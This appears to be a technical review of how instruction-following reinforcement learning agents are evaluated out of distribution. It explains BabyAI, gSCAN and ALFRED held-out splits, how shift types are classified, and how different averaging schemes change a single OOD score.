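# Averaging over types of distribution shift when testing instruction-following reinforcement learning agents

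## How instruction-following agents are trained and tested

An instruction-following agent is a program that carries out written instructions, such as "pick up the red key", in a simulated or physical environment. Researchers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. They then test the agents under conditions that were absent from training, such as objects the agent never had to fetch, instructions in new words, or rooms of a different size. Papers often average the results into a single out-of-distribution score. To interpret that score, readers need to know what happens in a test episode and how episodes can differ.

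### One episode in BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulated grid world for studying how agents learn to follow instructions. A typical instruction is "put the yellow ball next to the green box". The agent starts somewhere in a room that contains the ball, the box and several irrelevant objects. It has no map, and at each step it receives the instruction and a view of the seven-by-seven block of tiles in front of it. In the original encoding (described in *BabyAI 1.1*; Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020), three integers represent each tile: the type of object on it, the object's colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent then chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (to open a door, for instance) or done.

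An agent competent at putting a ball next to a box turns until it sees the ball, walks up to it, picks it up, finds the box and drops the ball on a neighbouring tile. Demonstrations of this task in a single room take about 12 steps on average. BabyAI groups its tasks into nineteen levels. The tasks in a level share a layout rule and either one instruction template or a fixed set of them; the Synth level, for example, mixes "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put next to" instructions. Some levels have a single room, and the larger ones usually have a three-by-three block of rooms. The template for the ball and box task, given on the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Put Next*, has blanks for two colours and two object types. Six colours and three types make 18 possible descriptions of an object, and so 306 instructions that name two different ones.

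The reward is sparse, meaning the agent receives none until it completes the task. If it finishes after n steps, it receives 1 − 0.9 × n/n_max, where n_max is the step limit for the level. If it runs out of steps, it receives 0. With a limit of 128 steps, an agent that finishes in 12 receives 0.92 and one that finishes in 100 receives 0.30. There is no partial credit, so an agent that runs out of steps after dropping the ball one tile short of the box receives 0, the same as one that spins in place for the whole episode.

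The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each action. In BabyAI the policy is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted so that a reward r at step t counts as γ^t × r. BabyAI experiments commonly set γ to 0.99, which gives the 12-step episode a return of about 0.81. Reinforcement learning runs the current policy through a batch of episodes, adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely, and repeats. When rewards are sparse, most early episodes contain no success to learn from, so learning is slow. Hui and colleagues found that an agent needed about 21,000 training episodes to reach 99% success on a level where it only has to go to a red ball. On the single-room "put next to" level, it needed about three million with the original network and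 one million with an improved one.

Agents can also be trained with offline reinforcement learning or imitation learning. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded episodes and their rewards, and the agent can't try anything new during training. Imitation learning uses no rewards and trains the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Hui and colleagues used it with a million demonstrations per level and reached at least 99% success on fifteen of the nineteen levels.

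BabyAI is no longer hard for agents built on large language models. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a study of skill learning in such agents, used only one of the five BabyAI tasks in a common test suite because a standard baseline had already saturated the other four. BabyAI is still useful for testing agents under distribution shift because researchers can control every object, word and wall in it.

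Robots offer no such control, and their policies are different. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that process camera images and an instruction in a vision-language core and output robot actions (Wulff and Cangelosi, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). *RT-2* (2023) described an early version of the training method, which combines vision-language pretraining with robot data.

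### Contexts for training and contexts for testing

Each new BabyAI episode brings a different room and usually a different instruction. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of variation with a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process represents one task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The contextual version adds a set C of contexts and a probability distribution p(c) over them. Written out, it is

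M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

Here S′ is the set of underlying states, A the actions, O the possible observations, R the reward function and T the transition rule. φ turns a state and a context into what the agent observes, and p(s′|c) gives the possible starting states in context c.

A context specifies a task instance. Everything except the set of actions may depend on it, and it cannot change during an episode. In a simulator, the context is often just the random seed used to generate a level. In BabyAI, the context c determines the walls, the objects and their places, the agent's starting position, and the instruction. The instruction belongs in the context because the reward depends on it. In the same room, "put the yellow ball next to the green box" and "pick up the green box" reward different outcomes. The agent receives the instruction in full but sees the room only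 a few tiles at a time. Kirk and colleagues similarly treat a self-driving car's destination as an observable part of the context that determines the reward.

Training uses a subset of the contexts, C_train, and testing uses another, C_test. Restricting the process to a subset means setting the probability of all other contexts to zero and rescaling the rest so that they sum to one. The test performance of a policy π is then its expected return over the test contexts:

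J(π) = E[ return of π in context c ], with c drawn from p(c) restricted to C_test.

The policy gets no further training on the test contexts, so the survey calls this "zero-shot" generalisation. One of the survey's standard examples is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce.

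A test measures different things depending on how its contexts relate to the training contexts. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses contexts that were deliberately excluded from training. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, ran both kinds of test on agents trained on eight BabyAI levels by offline reinforcement learning. Their ID contexts came from 128 seeds not used in training. Their OOD contexts each contained something absent from training. In one case, the object to find was a yellow box, although the training goals had included yellow keys and green boxes.

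Whether an episode is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the agent's training set. An episode with a yellow box is OOD for these agents but would be ID for an agent trained on yellow boxes. Usage also varies between papers. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) labels results on the training tasks "in-distribution" and reports unseen objects and unseen tasks separately. An ID score measured on the training tasks cannot show whether a policy has merely memorised them.

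### The generalisation gap

The difference between the two performances is the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = (expected return on C_train) − (expected return on C_test).

Researchers often compute the generalization gap from success rates, using fresh in-distribution (ID) contexts for the first term. An agent that performs equally badly everywhere has no gap, so a small gap does not mean that an agent performs well. Kirk and colleagues give the random policy as an example.

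In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) used a language model as the policy in a text-only version of BabyAI and trained it by reinforcement learning on "go to" instructions. They trained two more copies of the model by imitation, one from a scripted bot that always succeeds and one from episodes of the reinforcement-learning agent. At test time, they replaced the names of objects and colours with invented words such as "faze dax".

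| Agent | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Imitation of the bot | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Imitation of the reinforcement-learning agent | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Random actions | 0.30 | 0.30 (expected) | 0 |

The random agent reads nothing, so new names cannot change its expected score. Its gap is smaller than the reinforcement-learning agent's, even though it fails seven episodes in ten. The imitation agent, in the third row, has almost no gap but scores lower than the reinforcement-learning agent in both columns. The imitation scores have margins of 0.07 to 0.08, so the gap of −0.01 is not evidence that invented words helped, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.74 may also be due to chance.

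The same thing happens with current robot policies. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the vision-language-action model π0.5 on tasks that depend on spatial relations such as "to the left of". The model completed 98.8% of them under training conditions and 40.1% when both the layout and the instruction changed, a gap of 58.7 percentage points. With an empty instruction, it completed 6.3% and 6.7% respectively. The gap nearly vanished because the model could hardly do the tasks even under training conditions.

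Reporting the gap can still be useful. Benchmark tasks rarely resemble an agent's eventual use, and someone deploying an agent may prefer a policy that performs about as well as it did in training, even if its average performance is somewhat lower. Kirk and colleagues grant this, but recommend test performance in specific settings as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They add that a test set may be easier than the training set, in which case even a capable agent with a gap of zero may not generalise perfectly.

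### Scoring an episode

The BabyAI return reflects both whether the agent finished and how fast. Most papers report a simpler measure, the success rate, which is the share of test episodes in which the agent carried out the full instruction within the step limit. The goal-condition success rate gives partial credit. It is the share of the instruction's sub-goals that the agent met in each episode, averaged over episodes.

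McCallum and colleagues use the goal-condition success rate, and split "put a yellow ball next to the green box" into four sub-goals: go to a yellow ball, pick it up, go next to the green box, and put the ball down beside it. Suppose an agent finds the ball, picks it up and reaches the box, but the 128 steps run out before it drops the ball. The episode counts as 0 in the success rate but 3/4 in the goal-condition success rate.

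The measure comes from *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, where it is based on the state of the objects when the episode ends. For example, "put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato is in slices, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter scores 2/4. BabyAI's sub-goals also give credit for steps along the way, such as walking up to the ball, so a score of 50% in one benchmark does not correspond to 50% in the other. The success rate and this partial-credit measure are both still in use, and *LERa* (2025), on agents that revise their plans after an error, reports both. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), one model met all three conditions of an *ALFRED* task (clean a bar of soap and place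 it in the bathtub), while another met only one. The second model's episode counts as a failure under the success rate but scores 33% under the partial-credit measure.

The choice between task success and goal-condition success, which gives partial credit, can change how well an agent appears to generalise. Of the original *ALFRED* models, the one that did best in familiar rooms completed 4.0% of test tasks there and 0.4% in new ones, a drop of nine tenths. Its goal-condition success fell from 9.4% to 7.0%, a drop of a quarter. Much of that partial credit required little understanding of the task, since a model with no camera input still met 3.9% of the conditions in familiar rooms and 6.6% in new ones. Partial credit is useful when full successes are too rare to compare, but agents can earn some of it with little understanding, which makes the drop look smaller.

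Either measure can replace the return in the formula for J. The success rate, for instance, is the expected return when a finished task gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0 and there is no discount. A test score is therefore already an average over contexts, and it depends on p(c), which the test designer chooses, as well as on the agent. McCallum and colleagues chose p(c) when they decided which objects, positions and room sizes to hold out and drew 128 seeds for the tests. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead used one test set of reworded instructions and another of familiar goals in new combinations. If an agent copes with small rooms but gets lost in large ones, its score depends on how many large rooms the designer included, even before anyone decides how to weight the results.

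## How test conditions are sorted into shift types and held out

A designer who wants to know whether an agent gets lost in large rooms must hold out large rooms from training, change nothing else and report that score separately. Tests of unfamiliar objects and wordings need the same treatment. Researchers have proposed several schemes for sorting such changes into types, and these schemes group the same tests differently.

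### Three ways of sorting shifts

Suppose a robot arm has learned to follow instructions such as "put the green cup on the plate". In training, the object started either 10 to 15 cm or 25 to 30 cm from the plate, on one of three plain tables. Red cups stood in some of the training scenes, but no instruction asked for one. Five tests each change one thing:

| Test | Relation to training values | Component that changes | What the agent must cope with |
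|---|---|---|---|
| Object starts 20 cm from the plate | Interpolation | Initial state | Execution |
| Instruction asks for a red cup | New combination | Reward | Semantics |
| Familiar request in new words | Extrapolation | Observation | Semantics |
| Table with a patterned surface | Extrapolation | Initial state | Vision |
| Objects more slippery than any in training | Extrapolation | Transition | Execution |

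The second column follows Kirk and colleagues, who treat each feature of a context as a factor with a range of values. A test is interpolation if its values lie within the range covered in training. It is a new combination if the agent has seen each value in training, but never together. It is extrapolation if at least one value lies outside the training range. In their example, training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination, and a test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation. For factors with a natural order, such as distance, interpolation also includes values in a gap between two training ranges, such as 20 cm. Table surfaces have no order, so a new surface always counts as extrapolation.

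Kirk and colleagues connect this scheme to Hupkes and colleagues' classification of generalisation in language. New combinations test systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts. Extrapolation tests productivity, the ability to go beyond the lengths or amounts seen in training. Replacing a word with a synonym tests substitutivity.

The survey also gives an expected order of difficulty for standard methods. Interpolation along an ordered factor should be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, then extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally extrapolation along an unordered one. A test becomes harder as more factors leave the training range, and easier if training covered a wider range. An agent trained in rooms with two, three and four objects is more likely to succeed in a room with six than one trained only in rooms with two. The order doesn't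 account for whether a factor matters to the task. For example, the patterned table belongs to the hardest group, although the arm only has to ignore it.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes. They write the probability of one step of interaction as a product of five factors:

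p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s, o) × p(s′|s, a) × p(r|s, a, s′).

Here s is the current state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor gives one type of shift:

- An initial-state shift changes p(s) at the start of an episode, for instance the agent's starting position or the arrangement of the scene.
- An observation shift changes p(o|s), so that the same state produces a different observation, as when a sensor becomes noisy.
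- A policy-implementation shift changes p(a|s, o) through the way the policy runs, for instance at lower numerical precision. Further learning does not count.
- A transition shift changes p(s′|s, a), so that the same action in the same state has different results.
- A reward shift changes p(r|s, a, s′), so that the same step earns a different reward.

The formula has no separate term for the instruction, so a designer has to decide which term covers it. The table above assigns the goal to the reward, because moving a red cup earns reward under one instruction and nothing under another. It assigns the wording to the observation, because the agent gets the goal from the words. A designer who stores the instruction text in the starting state would classify changes in either the goal or the wording as initial-state shifts.

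Robotics researchers often sort tests into three groups by the kind of change the agent must handle. Vision covers changes in how the scene looks, semantics covers changes in the objects or words the agent must understand, and execution covers changes in the movements it must make. Studies that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning use these groups. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides 17 robot tasks more finely. Its visual tasks include putting an eggplant into a pot amid clutter, its motion tasks include reaching a plate at a different height, and its physical tasks include lifting a small battery. It separates semantic tasks, such as moving a toy skull, from language-grounding tasks, in which the robot must pick the named object out of two.

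The component scheme and the vision, semantics and execution scheme differ most clearly in how they classify changes to a scene's appearance. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, the observation mechanism changes only if the same state produces a different observation. A patterned table changes the scene from the start, so it is an initial-state shift, while tilting the camera above the old table is an observation shift. Robotics researchers would put both under vision. Kirk and colleagues also group them together in their survey, counting changed object colours and changed camera angles as variation in the observation function.

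This disagreement affects what conclusions a result supports. A paper could label an agent "robust to initial-state shifts" after testing it only on new starting distances and never on an unfamiliar table. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, so the label could mislead someone choosing between methods. Scores grouped under one scheme cannot be regrouped under another unless the paper also gives the score for each specific change. The safest practice is to report "new table surface" and "new starting distance" as separate shift types and group them afterwards.

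### Shifts in the instruction

Instructions can change in ways that have no counterpart in rooms and objects. For an agent trained on instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the green box", the main ones are:

- **Paraphrase:** the same request in other words, such as "set the yellow ball down beside the green box".
- **New word:** a name the agent has never read, such as the "faze dax" in Carta and colleagues' test.
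- **New attribute-object pair:** "yellow box", after training with yellow balls and green boxes.
- **New relation:** "the ball north of the box", after training with other directions only.
- **New order or number of sub-goals:** "open the red door, then the blue door", after training only with the reverse order, or a request for three objects after training with two.
- **New task:** stacking objects, after training only on fetching and placing them.

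A paraphrase leaves the correct actions unchanged, while a new pair, relation, order or task requires different ones, but in practice these types overlap. In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) had a language model rewrite the instructions of gSCAN, a grid-world benchmark, in more natural English. The vocabulary grew from 18 words to 859, and the number of sentence structures from 18 to 1,550. A test with these instructions would therefore combine paraphrase with many new words, unless training had included those words. In about 1% of cases, the rewriting also did not preserve the description of the target object, so an agent that followed the new wording faithfully might go to the wrong object.

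New tasks usually consist of familiar sub-goals in an unfamiliar sequence, so one designer may label a test condition "new task" while another labels it "new order". Readers can tell which shift was tested only if the paper prints the training and test instructions.

### gSCAN: one training set and separate tests

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN to measure several of these shifts separately. The agent receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle hesitantly" and a symbolic map of a six-by-six grid containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. It must output the full sequence of actions, such as walk, push, pull and turn left, and its answer counts only if the whole sequence is correct. The agent learns by imitating more than 300,000 demonstrations, without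 reinforcement learning.

Earlier benchmarks differed in how they organised such tests. SCAN, the text-only predecessor of gSCAN, has a separate split for each type of generalisation. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical form, combines all its types in one split. For gSCAN, Ruis and colleagues used one training set for eight separately scored test sets, and a second training set to test longer action sequences.

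In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) later tested a Transformer in which the command and the grid each affect how the other is processed. The table compares its scores with the original baseline's.

| Split | What training left out | Baseline, 2020 (%) | Qiu and colleagues, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (random split) | 97.69 | 99.95 |
| B | Colour words for yellow squares as targets | 54.96 | 99.90 |
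| C | Red squares as targets | 23.51 | 99.25 |
| D | Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | "Small" for circles of size 2 | 35.02 | 99.02 |
| F | Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.52 | 99.98 |
| G | "Cautiously", apart from one example | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| H | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.70 | 22.16 |
| I | Action sequences longer than 15 steps | 2.10 | not tested |

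Split F tests whether the agent can push a size-3 square, which it never did in training. It had pulled squares of that size and pushed circles and cylinders of that size. Large objects are heavy, and the agent must push them twice to move them one tile. To succeed, it had to infer that the square also needed two pushes, and it usually did.

Splits B, C, D, E, F and H all test new combinations of familiar things. South-west, for example, combines south and west. But the baseline's scores on these splits range from 0% to 92.5%, so the expected order of difficulty is of little use for predicting the score on any one of them. Spilsbury and colleagues draw a distinction that fits the 2021 results better. In B, C, E and F, the agent meets a new combination of inputs but can respond with familiar actions. In D, G and H, it must produce a new kind of action sequence. Qiu and colleagues' model scored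 above 99% on every split in the first group, but 0%, 0% and 22% on D, G and H.

The agent finished on the correct tile, whatever path it took, in 98% of the "cautiously" episodes and 88% of the "pull while spinning" episodes. It had identified the target object but could not move in the required manner. The failure was in execution, although the designers had changed the wording, which suggests a semantic shift. In the south-west episodes, the agent reached either the correct row or the correct column 78% of the time, but never both.

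Qiu and colleagues' model averaged 60% across the seven held-out splits from B to H, but its score on each split was more than 35 points above or below that average. The near-perfect scores also required a lot of data. On most splits, performance fell significantly when the model trained on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples.

Averaging can also hide a method's effects on individual splits. Ruis and colleagues augmented the training data by swapping phrases that appear in similar contexts. This raised the average score over splits B to H from 32.7% to 35.0%. It raised the score on red squares by 55 points, because swapping "red circle" and "yellow square" gives the agent practice with red squares as targets, but lowered the score on "pull while spinning" by 11 points. The score on yellow squares fell by 20 points, but the three training runs behind each yellow-square score varied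 so much (a standard deviation of 39 points) that the fall may be due to chance.

Spilsbury and colleagues reported substantially better results on a difficult split that earlier methods had not solved, with no loss of performance elsewhere. They trained one model to write related commands for the current grid and a second model to solve them. A third model then used these worked examples to answer the original command.

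High scores on attribute-object pairs did not extend to relations. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle" and left some relative positions out of training. Their model scored 59% when the target was north of the second object and 50% when it was south-west of it. The simple 2020 baseline scored 81% and 82%. When Qiu and colleagues removed the two-way connection between command and grid, their model's scores rose to 86% and 87%, but its score on red squares in the original benchmark fell from 99% to 32%. Similarly, *ReaSCAN* (2021), which extends gSCAN with more elaborate commands, reports that a model that handled new attribute combinations failed on new combinations of relations and on longer commands.

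### Building a held-out split

To build a split, a designer chooses an attribute, removes one of its values or pairs from all the training data, checks that nothing else changes, draws fresh seeds, and matches the difficulty of the ID and OOD tests. Each step can fail. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this procedure to six BabyAI levels, and its design shows several of the difficulties.

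The designer must be able to control or at least detect the attribute. Kirk and colleagues point out that an environment controlled only by a random seed cannot test a chosen shift, because the designer cannot request a particular room or object. BabyAI users often split by seed. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues worked around this limitation by generating an episode from each seed and reserving it for testing if its instruction contained certain phrases.

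On four of the levels, the held-out phrases were "red box", "green ball", "purple key", "yellow box", "blue ball" and "grey key", six of BabyAI's 18 colour-object pairs. Each colour appears once and each object type twice, so the agent still practises with every colour on two types of object and with every type in four colours. If the designers had removed all red objects instead, they would have tested a new word as well as new pairs.

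Next, the designer removes the value from all the training data. Removing examples at random does not create an OOD test, however many are removed. SCAN's random split withholds up to 99% of the examples, but according to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), it probably tests only the weakest level of systematic generalisation.

Searching only the instructions for a held-out item can also leave it in the training data in another form. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues' filter checked the instruction but not the room, so red boxes could still appear as irrelevant objects during training. This can be deliberate. In gSCAN's split C, red squares remain in training scenes as background objects, so the test measures whether an agent can pursue something it has seen but never had as a target. Split B also concerns a colour-shape pair but tests something different,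 because yellow squares are training targets 16,725 times and the command never mentions their colour.

Two of the BabyAI levels used other phrases, with less clear results. On the level where the agent opens doors in order, the filter held out phrases such as "open the blue door, then open the yellow door". It did not catch "open the yellow door after you open the blue door", which the level also uses, so training could include the held-out order in different words. Three of the five models the study compared scored 100% on this level, so it did little to separate them. On the Synth level, the filter held out "go to the red box" but not "pick up the red box". Synth therefore tests a new pairing of verb and object, while on four other levels no training instruction mentions a red box.

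Pretraining is another source of leakage. A vision-language-action model may have learned about red cups from its pretraining data even if its fine-tuning data contained none. Spilsbury and colleagues avoided pretrained models for this reason and trained only on each benchmark's own training set. Researchers who study large robot policies seldom have that option, but they can still report which training stage excluded an item, and they should check the earlier stages before describing it as unseen.

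Training can also turn an OOD condition into an ID one. Sharma and colleagues wrote four new instructions for existing robot scenes, such as "put yellow corn in red cup", and called them "OOD language". They then used an equal mix of the new and original instructions in reinforcement learning, which made the new ones ID for the policy. On a separate set of starting images, showing the same tasks as the original training set, the policy's success rate was 81%, against 74% for a policy trained without the new instructions. The 81% is an ID score, even though some of the training data was labelled OOD. Readers can interpret "OOD" only if the paper names the training set it refers to.

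After the removal, the designer checks that the test changes only the chosen attribute. Ruis and colleagues needed a larger grid to produce long action sequences, so their length test could have changed grid size as well as length. To avoid this, they trained a separate model on short sequences in the larger grid. That model scored 95% on new short sequences, 19% on sequences of 16 steps and below 1% on sequences of 18 steps or more. Since the grid was the same throughout, the drop came from the longer sequences.

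The agent's observations alone are not enough for this check. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Under the test conditions, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera mirrors the image. The first image shows "left" 70% of the time in both conditions, so a designer would notice the two changes only by comparing the images with the simulator's record of the true state.

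Both the OOD and ID tests need fresh seeds. The OOD test uses episodes with the held-out value, while the ID test uses new episodes without it, so that memorised episodes do not inflate the ID score. In gSCAN's random split, every test command appears in training with more than 170 different grids, but the test grids are new. The baseline's score of 97.7% on this split therefore shows how well it handles unfamiliar grids without any systematic shift.

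The final step is to match difficulty, because a held-out set can be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to novelty. One check is the score of an agent that picks an object at random and walks to it correctly. In gSCAN's red-square test, this agent would score 50% on "the square", since there are at most two candidates, 17% on "the red square" and 8% on "the small red square". The baseline scored 53%, 8% and 13% on these phrases. It did no better than a random choice on the first and worse on the second, so a test set with more "the square" commands would have given it a higher score even though it understood no more. In the test of "small", the baseline reached 53% when the command also named the colour, but the grid always held two circles of that colour, so guessing would have given about 50%.

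Layouts also need to match. If the held-out episodes have longer routes or more rooms, the agent may run out of steps for reasons unrelated to the shift. In a simulator, the simplest remedy is to reuse each test room, replace the red box with a blue one, update the instruction, and compare the two scores.

Even a well-chosen set of pairs can have different effects on different levels. One of Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues' comparison agents, a standard network that combined the instruction with a summary of what the agent had observed, succeeded in 46% of held-out episodes on a single-room level with several verbs. With the same six pairs, it succeeded in 99% on a four-room level where it had to visit objects in order. The gap between training and test returns was 0.45 on the first level and 0.02 on the second, so the first level's general difficulty does not explain the difference. The scores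 come from two training runs and 512 test episodes per level. A results table needs to show both the level and the shift type, since either one alone would have hidden this difference.

### New rooms and new tasks in ALFRED

In realistic environments, designers often hold out whole rooms, which makes it hard to change one thing at a time. *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (Corona, Fried and colleagues, 2020) describes the two validation sets of the household benchmark ALFRED. The "seen" set has new instructions and demonstrations in rooms from training. The "unseen" set has new rooms, with different layouts, furniture and object appearances. In the robot example's terms, an unseen room combines a vision shift with an execution shift, and we can't tell from the overall drop in performance how much each contributes.

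Breaking the score down by sub-goal gives some indication. Corona and colleagues moved the agent along an expert's route to the point where a sub-goal began and then let it continue alone. They weighted each success by path length, so that detours lowered the score. For a standard network, the average over eight types of sub-goal fell from 69% in seen rooms to 46% in unseen ones:

| Sub-goal | Seen rooms (%) | Unseen rooms (%) |
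|---|---|---|
| Heat an object | 82 | 89 |
| Cool an object | 88 | 90 |
| Pick up an object | 37 | 25 |
| Slice an object | 34 | 25 |
| Go to a place | 52 | 23 |
| Put an object down | 81 | 48 |
| Clean an object | 82 | 28 |
| Switch something on or off | 98 | 42 |

Scores for heating and cooling did not fall, while those for cleaning and switching fell by more than half. A network with a separate module for each type of sub-goal averaged 68% in seen rooms and 57% in unseen ones. Most of its advantage in unseen rooms came from cleaning, where it scored 67%, and switching, where it scored 73%. In navigation it scored 14%, below the standard network's 23%.

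Every sequence of sub-goals in ALFRED's own validation sets also occurs in training, so neither set tests new tasks. Corona and colleagues tested them by removing two task types from the training data: placing two objects, and stacking one object on another before placing them. Agents had practised the individual sub-goals, but usually in other sequences. On complete episodes in familiar rooms, the standard network completed 10.9% of the sub-goals in familiar tasks and 1.3% in each of the held-out types. In new rooms, it completed 7.1% in familiar tasks and none in the held-out types.

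These figures suggest that new tasks were harder for the 2020 models than new rooms, but the comparison does not control for the tasks' inherent difficulty. Fetching two objects takes more steps than fetching one, and an early mistake in a long episode can ruin the rest of it. Testing a network trained on the same two task types would show how much of the drop from 10.9% to 1.3% was due to the tasks being new.

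## How episode results are combined into one score

Testing an agent on several levels under several shift types produces a table of success rates, with a row for each level and a column for each shift type. Each cell's rate comes from a separate set of test episodes. To combine these rates into a single OOD score, researchers must decide how much weight to give each cell. This choice can change the score by several points even if the agent stays the same, and papers often don't state it.

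### Four averages from one table

Let s(l, t) be the success rate on level l under shift type t, and let w(l, t) be the weight of that cell. The averages in common use all have the form

A = Σ w(l, t) × s(l, t),

where the sum runs over all cells, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to one. To write out the weights, let n(l, t) be the number of episodes in a cell, n(t) the number in a whole column, n(l) the number in a whole row, and N the total. There are T shift types and L levels, and k(t) is the number of cells in column t that contain any episodes.

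| Average | Procedure | Weight of cell (l, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Episode-weighted mean | Pool all episodes | n(l, t) / N |
| Equal-weight mean over types | Pool the episodes in each column, then average the columns | (1/T) × n(l, t) / n(t) |
| Equal-weight mean over levels | Pool the episodes in each row, then average the rows | (1/L) × n(l, t) / n(l) |
| Nested mean | Average the cell scores in each column, then average the columns | (1/T) × 1/k(t) |

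A cell with n(l, t) episodes and a success rate of s(l, t) contains n(l, t) × s(l, t) successes. Adding up the successes in all cells and dividing by N therefore gives each cell the first weight, n(l, t)/N. The equal-weight means apply the same calculation within each column or row, then average the results. The nested mean does not use episode counts.

The following table is invented. It gives success rates, with the number of episodes in brackets.

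| Level | New object | New wording | Larger rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 90% (400) | 80% (100) | 60% (100) |
| Pick up an object | 80% (200) | 70% (100) | 40% (100) |
| Put an object next to another | 40% (100) | 30% (100) | not run |

The agent succeeded in 840 of 1,200 episodes, so the episode-weighted mean is 70.0%. Pooling by column gives 80%, 60% and 50%, which average 63.3%. Pooling by row gives 83.3%, 67.5% and 35%, which average 61.9%. Averaging the cell scores within each column gives 70%, 60% and 50%, so the nested mean is 60.0%. The next table shows how much weight each average gives to each shift type.

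| Average | Score | New object | New wording | Larger rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-weighted | 70.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Equal-weight over types | 63.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Equal-weight over levels | 61.9% | 55.6% | 30.6% | 13.9% |
| Nested | 60.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The equal-weight mean over types and the nested mean both weight the shift types equally, but they differ by 3.3 points because they combine episodes within a type differently. In the new-object column, 400 of the 700 episodes come from the easiest of the three levels. The equal-weight mean pools all 700 episodes, so the easiest level gets four-sevenths of the column's weight, whereas the nested mean gives it one third.

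Machine-learning papers often call the pooled figure a micro-average and the mean of group scores a macro-average. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right across three classes. The micro-averaged recall is 80.0%, but the macro-averaged recall is 74.4% because the classifier finds only half the cases in one class.

### Empty cells

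Nobody ran the "put next" level in larger rooms. The averages above leave that cell out, which makes larger rooms look easier than they probably are, because the column contains only the two easier levels. In the nested mean, leaving the cell out has the same effect as filling it with the column's average of 50%, which is optimistic for a level that scored 40% and 30% in the other columns. If the missing score were 10%, the nested mean would be 55.6%. The mean of the full table would lie between 54.4% and 65.6% whatever the missing score, and a paper can report that range alongside the average.

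Some cells are empty because the combination makes no sense. A level without doors cannot have a test with new door colours, so leaving that cell out loses nothing. Leaving out a cell that researchers skipped for lack of time or money can distort a comparison, especially if they skipped it for only one of the methods. In the gSCAN results, for example, averaging each method over every available split would include the 2020 baseline's very low score on long action sequences, but no matching score for Qiu and colleagues' model, which they did not test on that split. A comparison of two methods should average only over cells that have results for both.

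### The mixture of conditions behind an average

The weights in an average are nonnegative and sum to one, so they act as the context distribution p(c) in Kirk and colleagues' definition of test performance. Any average over shift types is therefore the expected score of an agent that meets each condition with a probability equal to its weight. In the invented table, 70.0% is the expected success rate if 58% of unfamiliar situations involve a new object and 17% involve a larger room. The designer may have written 700 object tests only because objects are easy to swap in a simulator, but pooling the episodes weights each shift as if its share of the tests were how often it occurs.

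*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that configure software environments, reports a similar accident on a smaller scale. Its pilot scored part of each task by the fraction of automatic checks that passed. Test authors wrote different numbers of checks for different tasks, so failing a single check produced five different scores across seven tasks. The benchmark now scores each part as pass or fail.

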